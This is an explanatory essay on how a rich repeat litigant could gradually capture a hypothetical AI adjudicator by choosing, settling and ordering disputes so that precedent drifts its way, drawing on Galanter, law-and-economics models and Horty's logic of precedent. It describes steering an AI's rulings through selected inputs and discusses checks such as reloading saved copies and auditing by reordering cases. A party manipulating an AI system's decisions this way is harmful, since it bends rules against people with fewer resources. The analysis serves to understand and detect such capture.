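# Strategic Litigation and the Gradual Capture of an AI Adjudicator

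## The adjudicator, its past rulings and what capture means

Strategic litigation means bringing, settling or dropping cases partly to influence later rulings. A civil rights organisation does this when it waits years for the right plaintiff, and an insurer does it when it settles with the one claimant whose case might set a costly precedent. It works because courts consult their past rulings when they decide new cases, so whoever shapes the early rulings gains some influence over later ones.

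Lawyers have long used strategic litigation in human courts, and it might also work on an AI adjudicator. Such an AI would decide disputes between communities under shared founding rules, backed by some power that enforces its decisions. A rich community could choose which disputes to bring, and in what order, so that the accepted meaning of the founding rules moves towards its own interests one ruling at a time. No such AI exists. The evidence comes from legal history, economic and mathematical models of case law, and experiments in which today's AI models act as judges, so applying any of it to an AI adjudicator requires inference.

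### Three communities and the word "reasonable"

Suppose three communities live side by side. Alder taxes its members heavily and spends the money on schools and long professional training. Birch is a religious community that holds its property in common. Cedar is a trading town with low taxes, and many people who leave the other two move there. All three have accepted a short set of founding rules. One rule is that any member may leave a community on reasonable terms, and an AI decides what is reasonable.

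Alder is by far the richest of the three, and because it trains so many people, it also has the most departures to dispute. That makes it what lawyers call a repeat player, a party that has many similar disputes over time and can therefore accept a bad outcome in one for the sake of a better rule later.

A surgeon moves from Alder to Cedar in the month she qualifies. Alder paid for ten years of her training, and she had signed an agreement to practise there, so Alder wants its money back. The founding rule gives her the right to leave, but it doesn't settle whether billing her for the training is a reasonable term or a way of keeping her in.

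### Where the idea of such an enforcer comes from

Most of this example is already in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick proposed a framework in which people found whatever communities they like, while a central authority stops the communities from invading one another, adjudicates conflicts they cannot settle peacefully and enforces each person's right to leave. He saw that this right would cause trouble, because someone leaving might have learned a skill at the community's expense after promising to use it there, or might be abandoning a family or escaping punishment. Nozick asked, "What may he take out with him?" and answered only that the principles would be complicated. He also set aside the question of how to control an authority strong enough to do all this, saying he had nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and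 balances.

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reproduced by Slate Star Codex Abridged. A united government, "UniGov", keeps the peace among island communities and gives anyone who wants to leave one a free ticket out. Alexander starts from free exit but goes on to consider terms for it. Some families would move to a high-tax community for its schools and leave once their children had grown up, so UniGov might tax them in their new homes for the benefit of the old one. But then a woman who had fled a community that oppressed her would be helping to fund it, so Alexander suggested that the money might go to UniGov instead. He guessed that the issue would be "a big deal in Archipelago politics".

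The idea of using an AI comes from "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) could uphold a set of rules for an extremely long time. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his account, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The power gives the AGI the means to do so, including military and police AIs built to defer to it in disputes and unclear cases. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have kept their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution,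 instead of relying on the Supreme Court as Americans now must. He adds that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, which is closer to the situation of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Reloading the original AI is a good check against its goals shifting. It is a weaker check against strategic litigation, which can work without changing the AI at all. If the accumulated precedents have shifted, an adjudicator with its original goals intact could read them in good faith and follow them. Similarly, if James Madison were given two centuries of case law and told to respect it, he might well rule as the Supreme Court does.

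Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, found no established literature on a superintelligent AI with a bounded governing role. Rost argues that legislatures and voters can delegate power to central banks and constitutional courts because they can monitor these bodies and take the power back, but that it is doubtful they could do either with a delegate far more capable than they are. Work on AI closer to today's systems is more modest. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe research on repositories of past decisions that would guide AI systems in new situations, and some scholars have proposed courts that would interpret the written constitutions of AI models.

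### Why the founding rules cannot settle it in advance

The founders of the three communities could have tried to write every term of departure into the rules. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart named two obstacles to regulating the future this way. Rule-makers are relatively ignorant of future facts, and their own aims are relatively indeterminate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) applies both obstacles to AI as well as to law.

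One example of ignorance of fact is that nobody at the founding thought of a leaver who wants to take a copy of the medical database she helped to build. Indeterminacy of aim is the harder problem. The founders wanted people to be free to go and communities to be able to pay for their own schools. Until the surgeon left, they had never had to decide how much of one they would give up for the other, so better drafting would not have helped.

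So the adjudicator has to supply something the text lacks. Its earlier rulings may not settle what to supply, because several rules can fit them equally well. As Caputo describes, a judge then has to choose among those rules by appeal to justice, policy or principle. Nozick made a related point about ethics. He thought the claim that infinitely many moral principles could account for a given set of judgments was at least as plausible as the claim that infinitely many theories could explain a given body of data.

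The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that in some disputes the opposing arguments are equally strong in law, or rest on considerations that nobody can rank against each other. A court that decides such a dispute makes no error whichever way it rules, but its decision still changes the law. This matters for capture because someone who audited Alder's disputes one at a time for mistakes could approve every ruling and still miss that the rule had changed a great deal.

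### Precedent, and the ways around it

A precedent is a past ruling that guides or constrains the decision in a later dispute. If the adjudicator orders the surgeon to repay Alder on the ground that a community may recover the cost of training from a member who agreed to stay, that ruling is a precedent for the next dispute over a trained member who leaves.

A past ruling can carry weight in two ways. It may be evidence of the right answer, because the adjudicator had good information and heard good arguments, and so was probably right. Or it may be part of the law, which a later court must apply even if it finds the ruling unconvincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first theoretical authority and the second practical authority. Some legal systems officially give past decisions only the weight of evidence, while English and American courts treat them as law. People in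 private life mostly do neither, and reconsider a decision when they come to doubt it. The designers of an AI adjudicator would have to choose among these approaches.

Stare decisis is the practice of treating precedents as binding. Under it, if a dentist who signed the same agreement leaves Alder a year after the surgeon, the adjudicator orders him to repay even though it now considers its ruling in the surgeon's case too harsh. The common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and other countries) binds later courts even to precedents that were wrong from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a choice, because a legal system could instead bind its courts only to rulings that correctly settled an open question.

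Distinguishing means declining to apply a precedent because the new dispute differs in a relevant fact, while leaving the precedent in force. For example, a nurse with the same agreement leaves because Alder has closed its only hospital, and the adjudicator releases her from the debt while other trained members continue to owe theirs. The new ruling must keep the old ruling's conditions, add at least one more, and be consistent with the old result. The nurse's ruling meets these requirements. It keeps the conditions that Alder paid for the training and that the member signed the agreement, and it adds the hospital's closure. It is also consistent with the old result, because the surgeon's hospital was open and he or she would still have to pay.

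Overruling replaces a precedent with a different rule. For example, the adjudicator might announce that it decided the surgeon's dispute wrongly and that no community may charge departing members for training. Courts that can overrule themselves usually require more than a belief that the old ruling was mistaken. Often, the mistake must be clear. In human systems, a higher court can also overrule a lower one. Unless the founders set up a second body above the AI adjudicator, only the adjudicator could undo its errors.

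Lawyers often disagree about how general a precedent is, and a litigant can exploit that uncertainty too. In one well-known case, a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer made the drinker ill, and the court ruled that the manufacturer could be liable even though it had no contract with her. That ruling could cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The surgeon's ruling could likewise cover surgeons, professional training, or education in general.

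### How four rulings could move the rule

Alder wants everyone who leaves to owe it something, but it knows it would lose if it asked for that outright. So it starts with the surgeon, against whom it has a strong case because she signed. It next pursues an engineer who signed nothing but knew that Alder expected its engineers to stay, then a bookkeeper whose only training was at the town's upper school, and finally a man of twenty who received only an ordinary childhood education from Alder. Each dispute resembles the one before it, and each time Alder argues that the difference is too small to matter. If the adjudicator agrees all four times, anyone who grew up in Alder will owe a debt when they leave, even though the wording of the founding rule has not changed.

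Nozick thought this kind of step-by-step argument rarely changes anyone's mind. The persuader starts with a distant example that the listener accepts, moves through a series of similar ones to the disputed case, and challenges the listener to say where the line falls. The listener, according to Nozick, admits that drawing the line is a problem but insists that, wherever it goes, the disputed case is on the other side.

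Unlike Nozick's listener, who only agreed with the earlier examples, an adjudicator that follows precedent has issued rulings on them, and stare decisis commits it to those rulings. It can still distinguish a new case from the earlier ones, and an adjudicator that does so readily could stop Alder at the bookkeeper. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to find a relevant difference and on whether anyone in the dispute has the skill and money to point it out.

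### Drift, persuasion and capture

Suppose an observer sees only that people who left Alder a decade ago paid nothing, while people who leave now pay a great deal. This gradual change in how the founding rules are applied is drift, whatever its cause. The cause might have nothing to do with litigation. For example, training may have become ten times as expensive, so that a departure that once cost Alder little now forces it to close a clinic.

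Alder may also have persuaded the adjudicator honestly, perhaps by arguing correctly that without repayment every community, including Cedar, would stop training surgeons. Such an argument should succeed regardless of who makes it or when. Capture is drift towards one party's interests caused by that party's resources and choice of cases, rather than by the founding rules or the merits. All three histories could produce the same list of rulings with the same winner. The presence of a campaigner (a party that conducts strategic litigation over a series of disputes) does not prove capture either, because a campaign may correct an injustice.

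A working test for capture is to ask whether the rule would be different if the same disputes had come in another order, or if other parties had brought them. If the man of twenty had come first among Alder's four disputes, the adjudicator might well have found that nobody chooses to go to school as a child, and ruled that childhood education creates no debt. The surgeon would still have to pay when she arrived later, because she signed, but the earlier ruling would be an obstacle to extending her case to everyone else's. The same four disputes would then have led to a different rule. Similarly, if Birch had brought the surgeon's dispute on identical facts, with an untrained elder to speak for it, and had lost, then something besides the merits was helping Alder.

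The order of disputes can affect a rule by accident, so a rule that depends on the order is evidence of capture only if the party that gained from the order also helped choose it. The test's "same disputes" must also include those that never reached a ruling. If Alder quietly forgives the debts of its most sympathetic leavers, reshuffling the published rulings will reveal nothing, because the disputes Alder would have lost are missing from them.

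Changing the parties can also suggest capture where there is none. Alder might pay for an accurate study of training costs that Birch could not have afforded, and win because of it. The rule would have been different with a poorer claimant, but a true fact persuaded the adjudicator. A fairer test in such a case is whether the adjudicator would still adopt the rule if both sides had the same evidence and equally good advocates.

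Historians cannot run the test on a human court, because its cases came in only one order, so they have to argue from comparisons. An AI adjudicator could in principle be restarted from a saved copy to decide Alder's four disputes again in all 24 possible orders. In this respect, capture might be easier to detect in an AI adjudicator than in a human court.

The example leaves open whether a party can move a rule by choosing and ordering its disputes, or whether opponents, chance and the adjudicator's own judgment usually prevent this. It also leaves open whether binding precedent helps or hurts. If the man of twenty wins first, precedent protects every later leaver whom Alder tries to charge for an ordinary childhood education. But if the surgeon's dispute comes first and the other three follow as Alder planned, precedent keeps the debt in place long after the adjudicator would no longer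 rule that way.

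## Choosing which disputes reach a ruling

Alder can influence the record of rulings without winning a case, because a debt it forgives or settles never produces a precedent. Human courts also rule only on the cases people bring to them, and people settle most disputes first.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, described who gains from choosing which disputes reach a ruling. A one-shotter, such as a divorcing spouse or someone hurt in a car crash, rarely goes to court and may have a lot at stake. A repeat player, such as an insurer or a prosecutor, has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-run interests. Galanter treated these as two ends of a scale. He did not equate repeat players with the rich, since a destitute alcoholic may appear in court constantly but lack the means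 to benefit from the experience.

Most of the advantages on Galanter's list have little to do with precedent. An insurer writes the contract that later disputes will be about, keeps specialists on its staff and gets to know the court's clerks. Opponents take its threats seriously because it has a reputation to protect. Losing one claim among thousands hardly hurts it, so it can take risks that an injured claimant with only one claim may not dare to take. It can lobby for new rules, judge which of them will change behaviour in practice, and pay to have those enforced. These advantages would make Alder a difficult opponent even if the adjudicator kept no precedents.

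Where rulings set precedents, a repeat player can also "play for rules". Galanter divided the outcome of a case into a tangible part, such as money or custody of a child, and a rule part, which is its effect on later cases. The one-shotter cares about the tangible part because she doesn't expect to litigate again. The repeat player also cares about the rule part, so it settles cases likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fights those likely to produce a favourable one. The one-shotter usually has no reason to refuse a fair settlement. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favour repeat players, even in a system that applies its rules impartially.

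He took an example from Macaulay's research on American car manufacturers and their dealers. A statute required manufacturers to treat dealers in good faith, and nobody yet knew what that meant. A dealer who had lost his franchise wanted money, while the manufacturer wanted guidelines for its field staff, so the manufacturer might sensibly spend $40,000 on lawyers to fight a case it could have settled for $10,000. Manufacturers could fight when the facts were bad for the dealer and settle when they were good. According to Macaulay, this produced a run of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

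Galanter also gave reasons not to expect too much of this. Few cases involve disagreement about the rule, so most decisions to settle have nothing to do with precedent. Organisations also act through employees, whose career interests may differ from the organisation's. A prosecutor may try a hopeless but well-publicised case so that the judge or jury takes responsibility for the acquittal instead of him. And if claimants' lawyers tell each other what they settled for, settlements start to work as precedents. Alder would have this problem if its leavers kept in touch, because each forgiven debt would encourage the next leaver to hold out.

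### A hundred disputes before an impartial judge

Suppose Alder has 100 disputes with people who have left, and its chances of winning them are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If all 100 went to a ruling, an impartial adjudicator would find for Alder in about 50. Instead, Alder settles every dispute in which its chance is below 0.7. About 30 go to a ruling, with an average chance of 0.85, and Alder wins about 25. Someone reading the record would see Alder winning about five rulings in six, although the adjudicator was impartial in every one.

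This is a selection effect, meaning that the disputes that reach a ruling differ from all the disputes that arise. If the other 70 had gone ahead, Alder would have won about 25 and lost about 45, so it gave up half its wins to avoid nine-tenths of its losses.

Alder may have paid nothing for this. If each debt is worth 1,000 coins and Alder settles for what a ruling would bring it on average, it collects as much in total as it would have by fighting, and both sides save their legal costs. Settling becomes expensive only if leavers also care about the precedent, or know that Alder does and hold out for better terms.

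The harm from the skewed record depends on how the adjudicator reads it. An adjudicator that took the 30 rulings as a fair sample would wrongly conclude that Alder's claims are usually sound. A more careful one would notice that all 30 claims were strong and that the victories are narrow. But even a careful adjudicator would lack the 45 defeats that would have shown where Alder's right to payment ends. Losing to the bookkeeper, for instance, would have set a precedent that training at the upper school creates no debt. Because Alder settled with him, the question is still open when it finds a weaker opponent.

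The example favours Alder by assuming that it can estimate its chances accurately, that every leaver accepts its offer, and that no ruling changes the odds in the next dispute. The second assumption would fail if, for example, leavers formed a union that refused to settle any dispute in which Alder's chance of winning was below 0.3. Then 60 disputes would reach a ruling, Alder would win about 30, and the record would be balanced again. But the union's members would have to turn down good offers to help strangers, and if Alder dropped its claims, the union would need a way to bring the disputes itself.

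Galanter cites figures on one very selective litigant, the US government. The Solicitor General, who decides which of its defeats to take to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in about one-tenth of them, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought. Appellants of all kinds won about two-thirds, so the government's selectivity went with only a slightly higher success rate. The comparison is rough, since the Supreme Court itself turns away most of the cases people bring to it.

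### Paying to prevent a precedent

In 1989 the school board of Piscataway, New Jersey, laid off Sharon Taxman, a white business teacher, and kept Debra Williams, who was equally senior and the only Black teacher in the department. The board said it wanted to preserve diversity. Taxman won in the lower courts, and the appeals court ruled broadly that employers could not favour a Black worker over a white one except to remedy past discrimination. The board appealed against the advice of some civil rights advocates, and the Supreme Court agreed to take the case, with the hearing set for January 1998.

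The advocates expected to lose and feared a ruling that would outlaw most affirmative action in employment. In November 1997 the board settled with Taxman for $433,500. The Los Angeles Times' *Civil Rights Leaders Pay to Settle Key Bias Case* reports that civil rights leaders raised more than $308,000 of the settlement from individual donors and the board paid about 30%. The Black Leadership Forum, a coalition that included the heads of several major civil rights organisations, arranged the deal. Walsh (1997), in *N.J. District Settles Case On Race Bias*, reports that Taxman received $186,000, which covered the back pay she had won plus interest, and the rest went on legal costs.

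Both sides behaved as Galanter would have predicted. Taxman had always wanted the matter closed, and her lawyer said only her wishes counted. The people who paid her cared about the legal rule. Hugh Price of the Urban League, which helped arrange the settlement, said that "bad cases make bad law". The Clinton administration had urged the Supreme Court not to take the case because its facts, a layoff decision between two equally senior employees, were so unusual.

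The payers were not parties to the case. If this were also possible before an AI adjudicator, Alder could pay to avoid precedents in disputes between Birch and Cedar as well as in its own. But a settlement prevents only the next ruling, and the settlement in this case left the appeals court's decision in place.

The case also shows how hard it is to tell capture from prudence. The civil rights groups thought they were keeping an unrepresentative dispute from setting a national rule, but segregationists could have used the same method. Gerald Reynolds, who led a conservative Black organisation, asked people to imagine wealthy racists paying in 1954 to stop the Supreme Court from hearing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which it ruled against school segregation.

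### Do bad rules get challenged out of existence?

Some economists have drawn a much more optimistic conclusion from the fact that litigants choose the cases. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately argued that litigation tends to remove bad rules, even if judges don't know which rules are bad. By good rules they meant efficient ones, which keep the combined cost of harms and precautions as low as possible, whoever bears it. An efficient rule may not be faithful to a set of founding rules, but if bad rules do attract challenges until they are overturned, a campaigner would struggle to keep one in place.

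Both arguments build on a simple account of why anyone goes to court. If the claimant expects to gain less from a ruling than the defendant expects to lose, some payment will suit them both, and they settle. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton, 2005) gives the usual condition for a trial as (p − q) × J > C. Here p is the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning, q is the defendant's estimate of that same chance, J is the sum in dispute and C is the two sides' combined legal costs. Suppose Alder claims 100,000 coins from the surgeon and puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while the surgeon puts it at 0.5. The difference between their estimates is worth 20,000 coins, so they go to a ruling only if their combined costs are lower than that.

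Rubin assumed that both sides have a lasting interest in the rule. Suppose a rule will cost Cedar 10 million coins over the coming years and save Alder 6 million. Cedar has more to gain from a reversal than Alder has to lose, so Alder cannot afford to buy Cedar off, and Cedar keeps challenging the rule until it wins, perhaps by luck. Alder would then gain only 6 million by restoring the old rule, and Cedar, with 10 million at risk, can afford to pay Alder to stay out of court. The challenges therefore stop once the efficient rule has replaced the inefficient one.

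Priest reached a similar result without assuming that anyone cares about precedent. Inefficient rules cause costlier accidents and broken deals, so the sums in dispute are larger, and people are more likely to go to court over larger sums. Judges therefore see inefficient rules more often and, whatever their reasons for overturning rules, will overturn inefficient ones more often.

Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, doubted both arguments because of how precedent works. In Rubin's model, one efficient ruling replaces the old rule, while an inefficient ruling changes nothing. They thought it more realistic that each ruling slightly strengthens or weakens the existing rule, and that one new opinion will not outweigh a hundred old ones. Anyone who challenges an entrenched bad rule will then probably lose and leave it stronger. The same objection reverses Priest's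 argument, because if people litigate bad rules more often, those rules gain more supporting precedents.

Landes and Posner still found some tendency towards efficiency when both sides have equal stakes. Disputes go to trial mainly where the precedents already favour the efficient rule, and that rule grows stronger. People obey inefficient rules without challenging them. Landes and Posner suspected that this lack of challenges came from their assumption that the two sides agree about the odds of winning. In reality, disagreement about the odds is probably the main reason people go to court.

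Alder and the surgeon do not have equal stakes. Landes and Posner expected the side with more riding on later cases to spend more on the present one, and so to win more often. In their example of accidents at railway crossings, the railway will face many more claims and the victim probably none. If precedents only slightly favour victims, the railway may be able to spend enough to become the likely winner, and will then welcome trials and build up precedents in its favour. If precedents strongly favour victims, no sensible amount of spending will help, so the railway settles and the rule survives. If an AI adjudicator's rulings responded to spending in a similar way, Alder's spending would have the most effect in the early years, while the meaning of "reasonable terms" was still unsettled.

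Landes and Posner expected less trouble where people can write their own terms in advance, since they can then agree to set a bad rule aside. A surgeon negotiating over her training might be able to do this, but a child born in Alder cannot, so there is less protection against a bad rule on childhood education.

In *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982), Rubin himself stressed how much depends on who the litigants are. If both sides have a lasting interest, the law tends towards efficiency. If neither does, the law stays as it is. If only one does, precedents come to favour that side whether or not the result is efficient, because it can outspend its opponents, wait for an especially suitable case, or keep litigating until it wins. The economist Jack Hirshleifer generalised the point, arguing that law moves towards whichever side can more easily organise and raise money. Hylton calls this the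 "bidding theory".

Rubin later conceded in *Judge Made Law* (1998) that these models had failed to explain why judge-made law should be efficient, "perhaps because the law is not so efficient" as Posner had argued. He also reports Gillian Hadfield's argument that judges who see only a biased sample of possible cases cannot move the law towards efficiency even if they want to. An AI adjudicator that sincerely tried to apply its founding rules well would face the same difficulty with Alder's 30 disputes.

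On this reasoning, if each leaver defends herself alone, the rule should drift Alder's way because only Alder has a lasting interest in it. But Cedar gains from every trained person who arrives, so it might pay for their defence and make sure that weak claims are contested. The litigation would then look more like the kind Rubin described in 1977.

A lopsided record can also arise when nobody is trying to shape the rules. Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle the disputes with an obvious winner, so the ones that remain are close and each side wins about half. Hylton showed that a side can win more than half if it knows more than its opponent. Someone hit by a train often cannot tell whether the railway was careless, but the railway can. Railways settle when they were careless and go to court and win when they were careful, so the courts appear to favour railways although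 no judge has tried to. Alder's 85% success could likewise come from knowing the facts better and fighting when it is right. An auditor of an AI adjudicator would therefore learn little from win rates alone, and would have to look at the settlements.

### Counting who wins

Researchers have tested Galanter's thesis mostly by counting wins. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, reviewed this work and found that individuals consistently do badly against organisations. Hamzehzadeh (2010), in *Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter*, tested whether experience matters by studying a random sample of 226 of Wal-Mart's employment cases from the 1960s to the 2000s, as the company grew. The results supported Galanter's prediction that Wal-Mart would do better once it had become a repeat player. But Wal-Mart also became far richer over those decades, and employment law changed,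 so this is weak evidence that playing for rules was the cause.

The pattern is less clear in the highest courts. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer) compared ten categories of litigant before the US Supreme Court over 36 years. Success rates differed widely but did not consistently favour litigants with more resources, and the Court's changing ideology seemed to matter more. *The Supreme Court’s Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing. Here’s What the Data Says* (Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz, 2026) also links the Court's growing tendency to favour richer parties to the appointment of justices. In Britain, *Haves and Have-nots before the Law Lords* (Hanretty, 2013) found that higher-status parties had an advantage in appeals to the House of Lords between 1969 and 2003, but that this advantage belonged largely to the government.

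The most informative of these tests comes from Israel, because it includes settlements. Dotan (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, examined the files of the High Court of Justice for every second year from 1986 to 1994. He compared 267 petitions by companies and business associations with 517 by "have-nots", including prisoners, immigrants, disabled people and welfare claimants. Every petition was against a public agency, so both groups faced the same kind of opponent. The court was also unusually welcoming to poor petitioners. Its fee was about $100, petitioners did not need a lawyer, and its judges had a reputation for protecting individuals against the state.

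| | Companies | Have-nots |
|---|---|---|
| Won fully or partly, when the court ruled | 20 of 78 (25.6%) | 19 of 191 (9.9%) |
| Gained all or part of their aims, when it did not | 97 of 148 (65.5%) | 139 of 200 (69.5%) |
| Overall success, leaving out unclear outcomes | 51.8% | 40.4% |

Companies did much better than have-nots in court, but have-nots did at least as well outside it, where Galanter would have expected repeat players' bargaining skill to help them. Having a lawyer seems to explain much of the remaining gap. Have-nots with a lawyer succeeded 58.6% of the time, more often than companies did, while those without one succeeded 27.5% of the time. Some of that difference may arise because lawyers turn away hopeless cases. Dotan concluded that a sympathetic court can reduce the advantage of the "haves" but that a lack of money for lawyers still holds poorer petitioners back.

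His figures also bear on how disputes are chosen for a ruling, though he was not testing this. The real repeat players were the public agencies, which were in every case. Across both groups, the agencies won 230 of the 269 petitions on which the court ruled, about 85%. Yet petitioners got at least part of what they wanted in 236 of the 348 that ended in a settlement or withdrawal. The record would look like this if agencies gave way whenever they expected to lose, as Alder does in the example. But the judges also influenced which petitions ended without a ruling, by hinting to petitioners that their cases were weak or inviting agencies to reconsider.

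Win rates cannot show whether the rules changed. A manufacturer that settles every case it is likely to lose and fights every case it is likely to win may pay out large sums and still get the law it wants. *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (Albiston, 1999) examines this more directly, through judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, an American statute that gives employees unpaid leave. It finds that workers who succeed in getting what they are owed often drop out of the judicial record, which Albiston calls "losing by winning". *Losers' Rules* (Gertner, 2012), written by a former federal judge, makes the same complaint about discrimination law, where employers settle the strong claims and litigate the weak ones. Both works support the idea that selective settlement can shape the law, which is the mechanism that matters for capture, but neither measures how far the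 law would have gone the other way if the missing cases had reached a judge.

Epp found good evidence that one-shotters improve their position by organising, as equal pay campaigners did, and as poor people did once legal services programmes represented them. He also describes how the repeat player's habits can backfire. Businesses that sent professional representatives to tax audits did worse than they would have without them, apparently because they lost the auditor's trust.

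Another way to weaken a repeat player is to limit its chances to "play for rules", or choose disputes for the precedents they might set. In *Why the "Haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, Gilad (2010) examined a British ombudsman scheme that dealt informally with complaints against firms, and tentatively proposed that large firms have less opportunity to play for rules there because informal decisions are typically so indeterminate. That indeterminacy also leaves more room for the decision-makers' mental shortcuts. If an AI adjudicator worked this way, Alder might have little reason to choose its disputes for their precedents, but it could still study which kinds of leaver the AI tends to disbelieve, and pursue those.

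## How one ruling limits the next

Choosing which disputes reach a ruling helps Alder only if those rulings affect later ones. Part of the effect is logical, because the adjudicator would contradict itself if it decided certain new disputes differently from old ones. But a judge may take Alder's next step even when refusing it would not contradict earlier rulings, and a campaigner relies on that too.

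### What a past ruling settles

The philosopher John Horty worked out the logic of how one ruling limits the next in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) restates his definitions. A dispute consists of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. In a trade secret dispute, for example, the fact that the defendant got the secret by deception favours the plaintiff, and the fact that the information was available elsewhere favours the defendant. A factor is either present or absent and has no numerical weight.

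Suppose Alder now wants more than repayment and tries to stop debtors from leaving until they have paid. Two factors favour Alder: the person trying to leave owes it money, and before she took on the debt, Alder gave notice that debtors would have to stay. Two factors favour her: staying would cause her serious hardship, and she is a minor.

In Horty's result model, a past ruling settles a new dispute if the new dispute is at least as strong for the side that won. The new dispute must contain every factor that favoured the winner and no factor favouring the loser that was absent from the earlier one. If Alder has won against a leaver who owed a debt and had notice but pleaded hardship, it must also win against the next leaver who owes a debt and had notice, and whose only plea is hardship. If the next leaver had no notice, or is a minor, the adjudicator may decide either way.

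In the reason model, the adjudicator also states which of the winner's factors were enough to justify the result. This ranks that reason above all the loser's factors in the dispute taken together, and no later ruling may contradict the ranking. If the stated reason is debt and notice, the ranking is {debt, notice} > {hardship}. Liu and colleagues treat the result model as the special case in which the reason includes all the winner's factors.

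The stated reason for a ruling can matter more to a campaigner than the victory. If the adjudicator had said in the same dispute that the debt alone was enough, the ranking would be {debt} > {hardship}. Alder would then be sure of winning against debtors who had no notice and plead only hardship, although no such debtor had yet come before the adjudicator.

### Three rulings that nobody had to make

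Suppose the adjudicator is more cautious than that, so Alder has to proceed in steps. Alder brings disputes against a weaver, then a carpenter, then a sixteen-year-old apprentice, and wins all three.

| Leaver | For Alder | For the leaver | Stated reason | Ranking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | debt, notice | hardship | debt and notice | {debt, notice} > {hardship} |
| Carpenter | debt | hardship | debt | {debt} > {hardship} |
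| Apprentice | debt | hardship, minor | debt | {debt} > {hardship, minor} |

The rulings are consistent because each ranks Alder's reason above the leaver's factors. Yet the adjudicator could have stopped siding with Alder at any point. When the carpenter's dispute arrived, it had decided only that debt and notice together outweigh hardship. It could have released him on the ground that hardship outweighs debt alone, without contradicting its ruling on the weaver.

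The adjudicator was also free to release the apprentice, but not because of hardship alone, since it had already ranked debt above hardship in the carpenter's dispute. It could have held that being a minor outweighs a debt, or that being a minor and hardship together do.

After the third ruling, the adjudicator must hold back any debtor who can plead only hardship, youth or both. An auditor who checked the record for contradictions would find none. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues for seeing courts as ranking reasons rather than creating and modifying rules. On this view, the adjudicator added a ranking each time and left its earlier rulings unchanged. Over three rulings, it went from holding back an adult who had fair warning to holding back a child who had none.

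### The same disputes in reverse

Suppose the apprentice's dispute comes first and she wins, because hardship and being a minor together outweigh her debt. The ranking is {hardship, minor} > {debt}. A debt alone is no longer enough for the adjudicator to hold back a minor who faces hardship, so Alder's campaign cannot reach its end point. Alder can still win against the weaver and the carpenter, who are adults.

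The stated reason for the early defeat determines how much it protects other people. If the adjudicator had released the apprentice for hardship alone, it would have to release the carpenter too, and only the weaver's dispute would remain open. If it had released her only because she was a minor, every minor whose debt is the only factor against them could leave, with or without hardship, but the carpenter would gain nothing.

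The block is also incomplete, because the adjudicator has only compared the apprentice's factors with a debt. If Alder starts giving every schoolchild a written notice, the next apprentice's dispute will involve both a debt and a notice, and the adjudicator can hold her back without contradicting its earlier ruling. A repeat player that controls the facts of its future disputes, as Galanter's insurer does by drafting the contracts, can add whatever factor it lacked last time.

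Losing early can still damage a litigant's cause. Blackman (2009), in *What's the Opposite of a Slippery Slope?*, gives the example of *Kelo*, a case about a city's power to take private homes for redevelopment. The Institute for Justice, an American property-rights group, took the case to the Supreme Court although many experts warned that the group could lose. It did lose, and in Blackman's view the decision left almost no meaningful court review of such takings. But the decision also provoked many state legislatures into passing the protections the group wanted. The three communities would have no such remedy unless the founders had given them a way to amend the rules.

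Horty assumes that the record initially contains no contradictions, but Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) point out in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* that real records do. In their example, one plaintiff wins a trade-secret dispute, and another with a stronger claim loses. A third dispute is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the result model requires both outcomes. Common-law courts usually follow the more recent decision of the higher court. A lone AI adjudicator has no higher court, so if it adopted this practice it would follow the most recent decision, and Alder could undo a long line of defeats by winning the latest dispute. The adjudicator could guard against this by searching the whole record for conflicts before each ruling.

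### Why judges take steps they could refuse

Horty's models leave the adjudicator free whenever a dispute contains a new factor for the side that lost last time. (It would have much less freedom in a model where it copied the ruling from the most similar past dispute.) Horty's models don't explain why the adjudicator would keep using that freedom in Alder's favour. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, offers several explanations. He defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later reach one you oppose. On this definition, a slippery slope can exist even if someone could draw a sensible line between the two decisions, because later judges may not draw it.

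A judge who takes past rulings as evidence of what is right may come to believe the principle behind them and apply it more widely. That judge may find a ruling's limits less persuasive than its principle. Volokh gives the example of a court that allows bans only on racial, sexual and religious insults. A later judge may be convinced that insults deserve little protection and see no reason to single out those three kinds.

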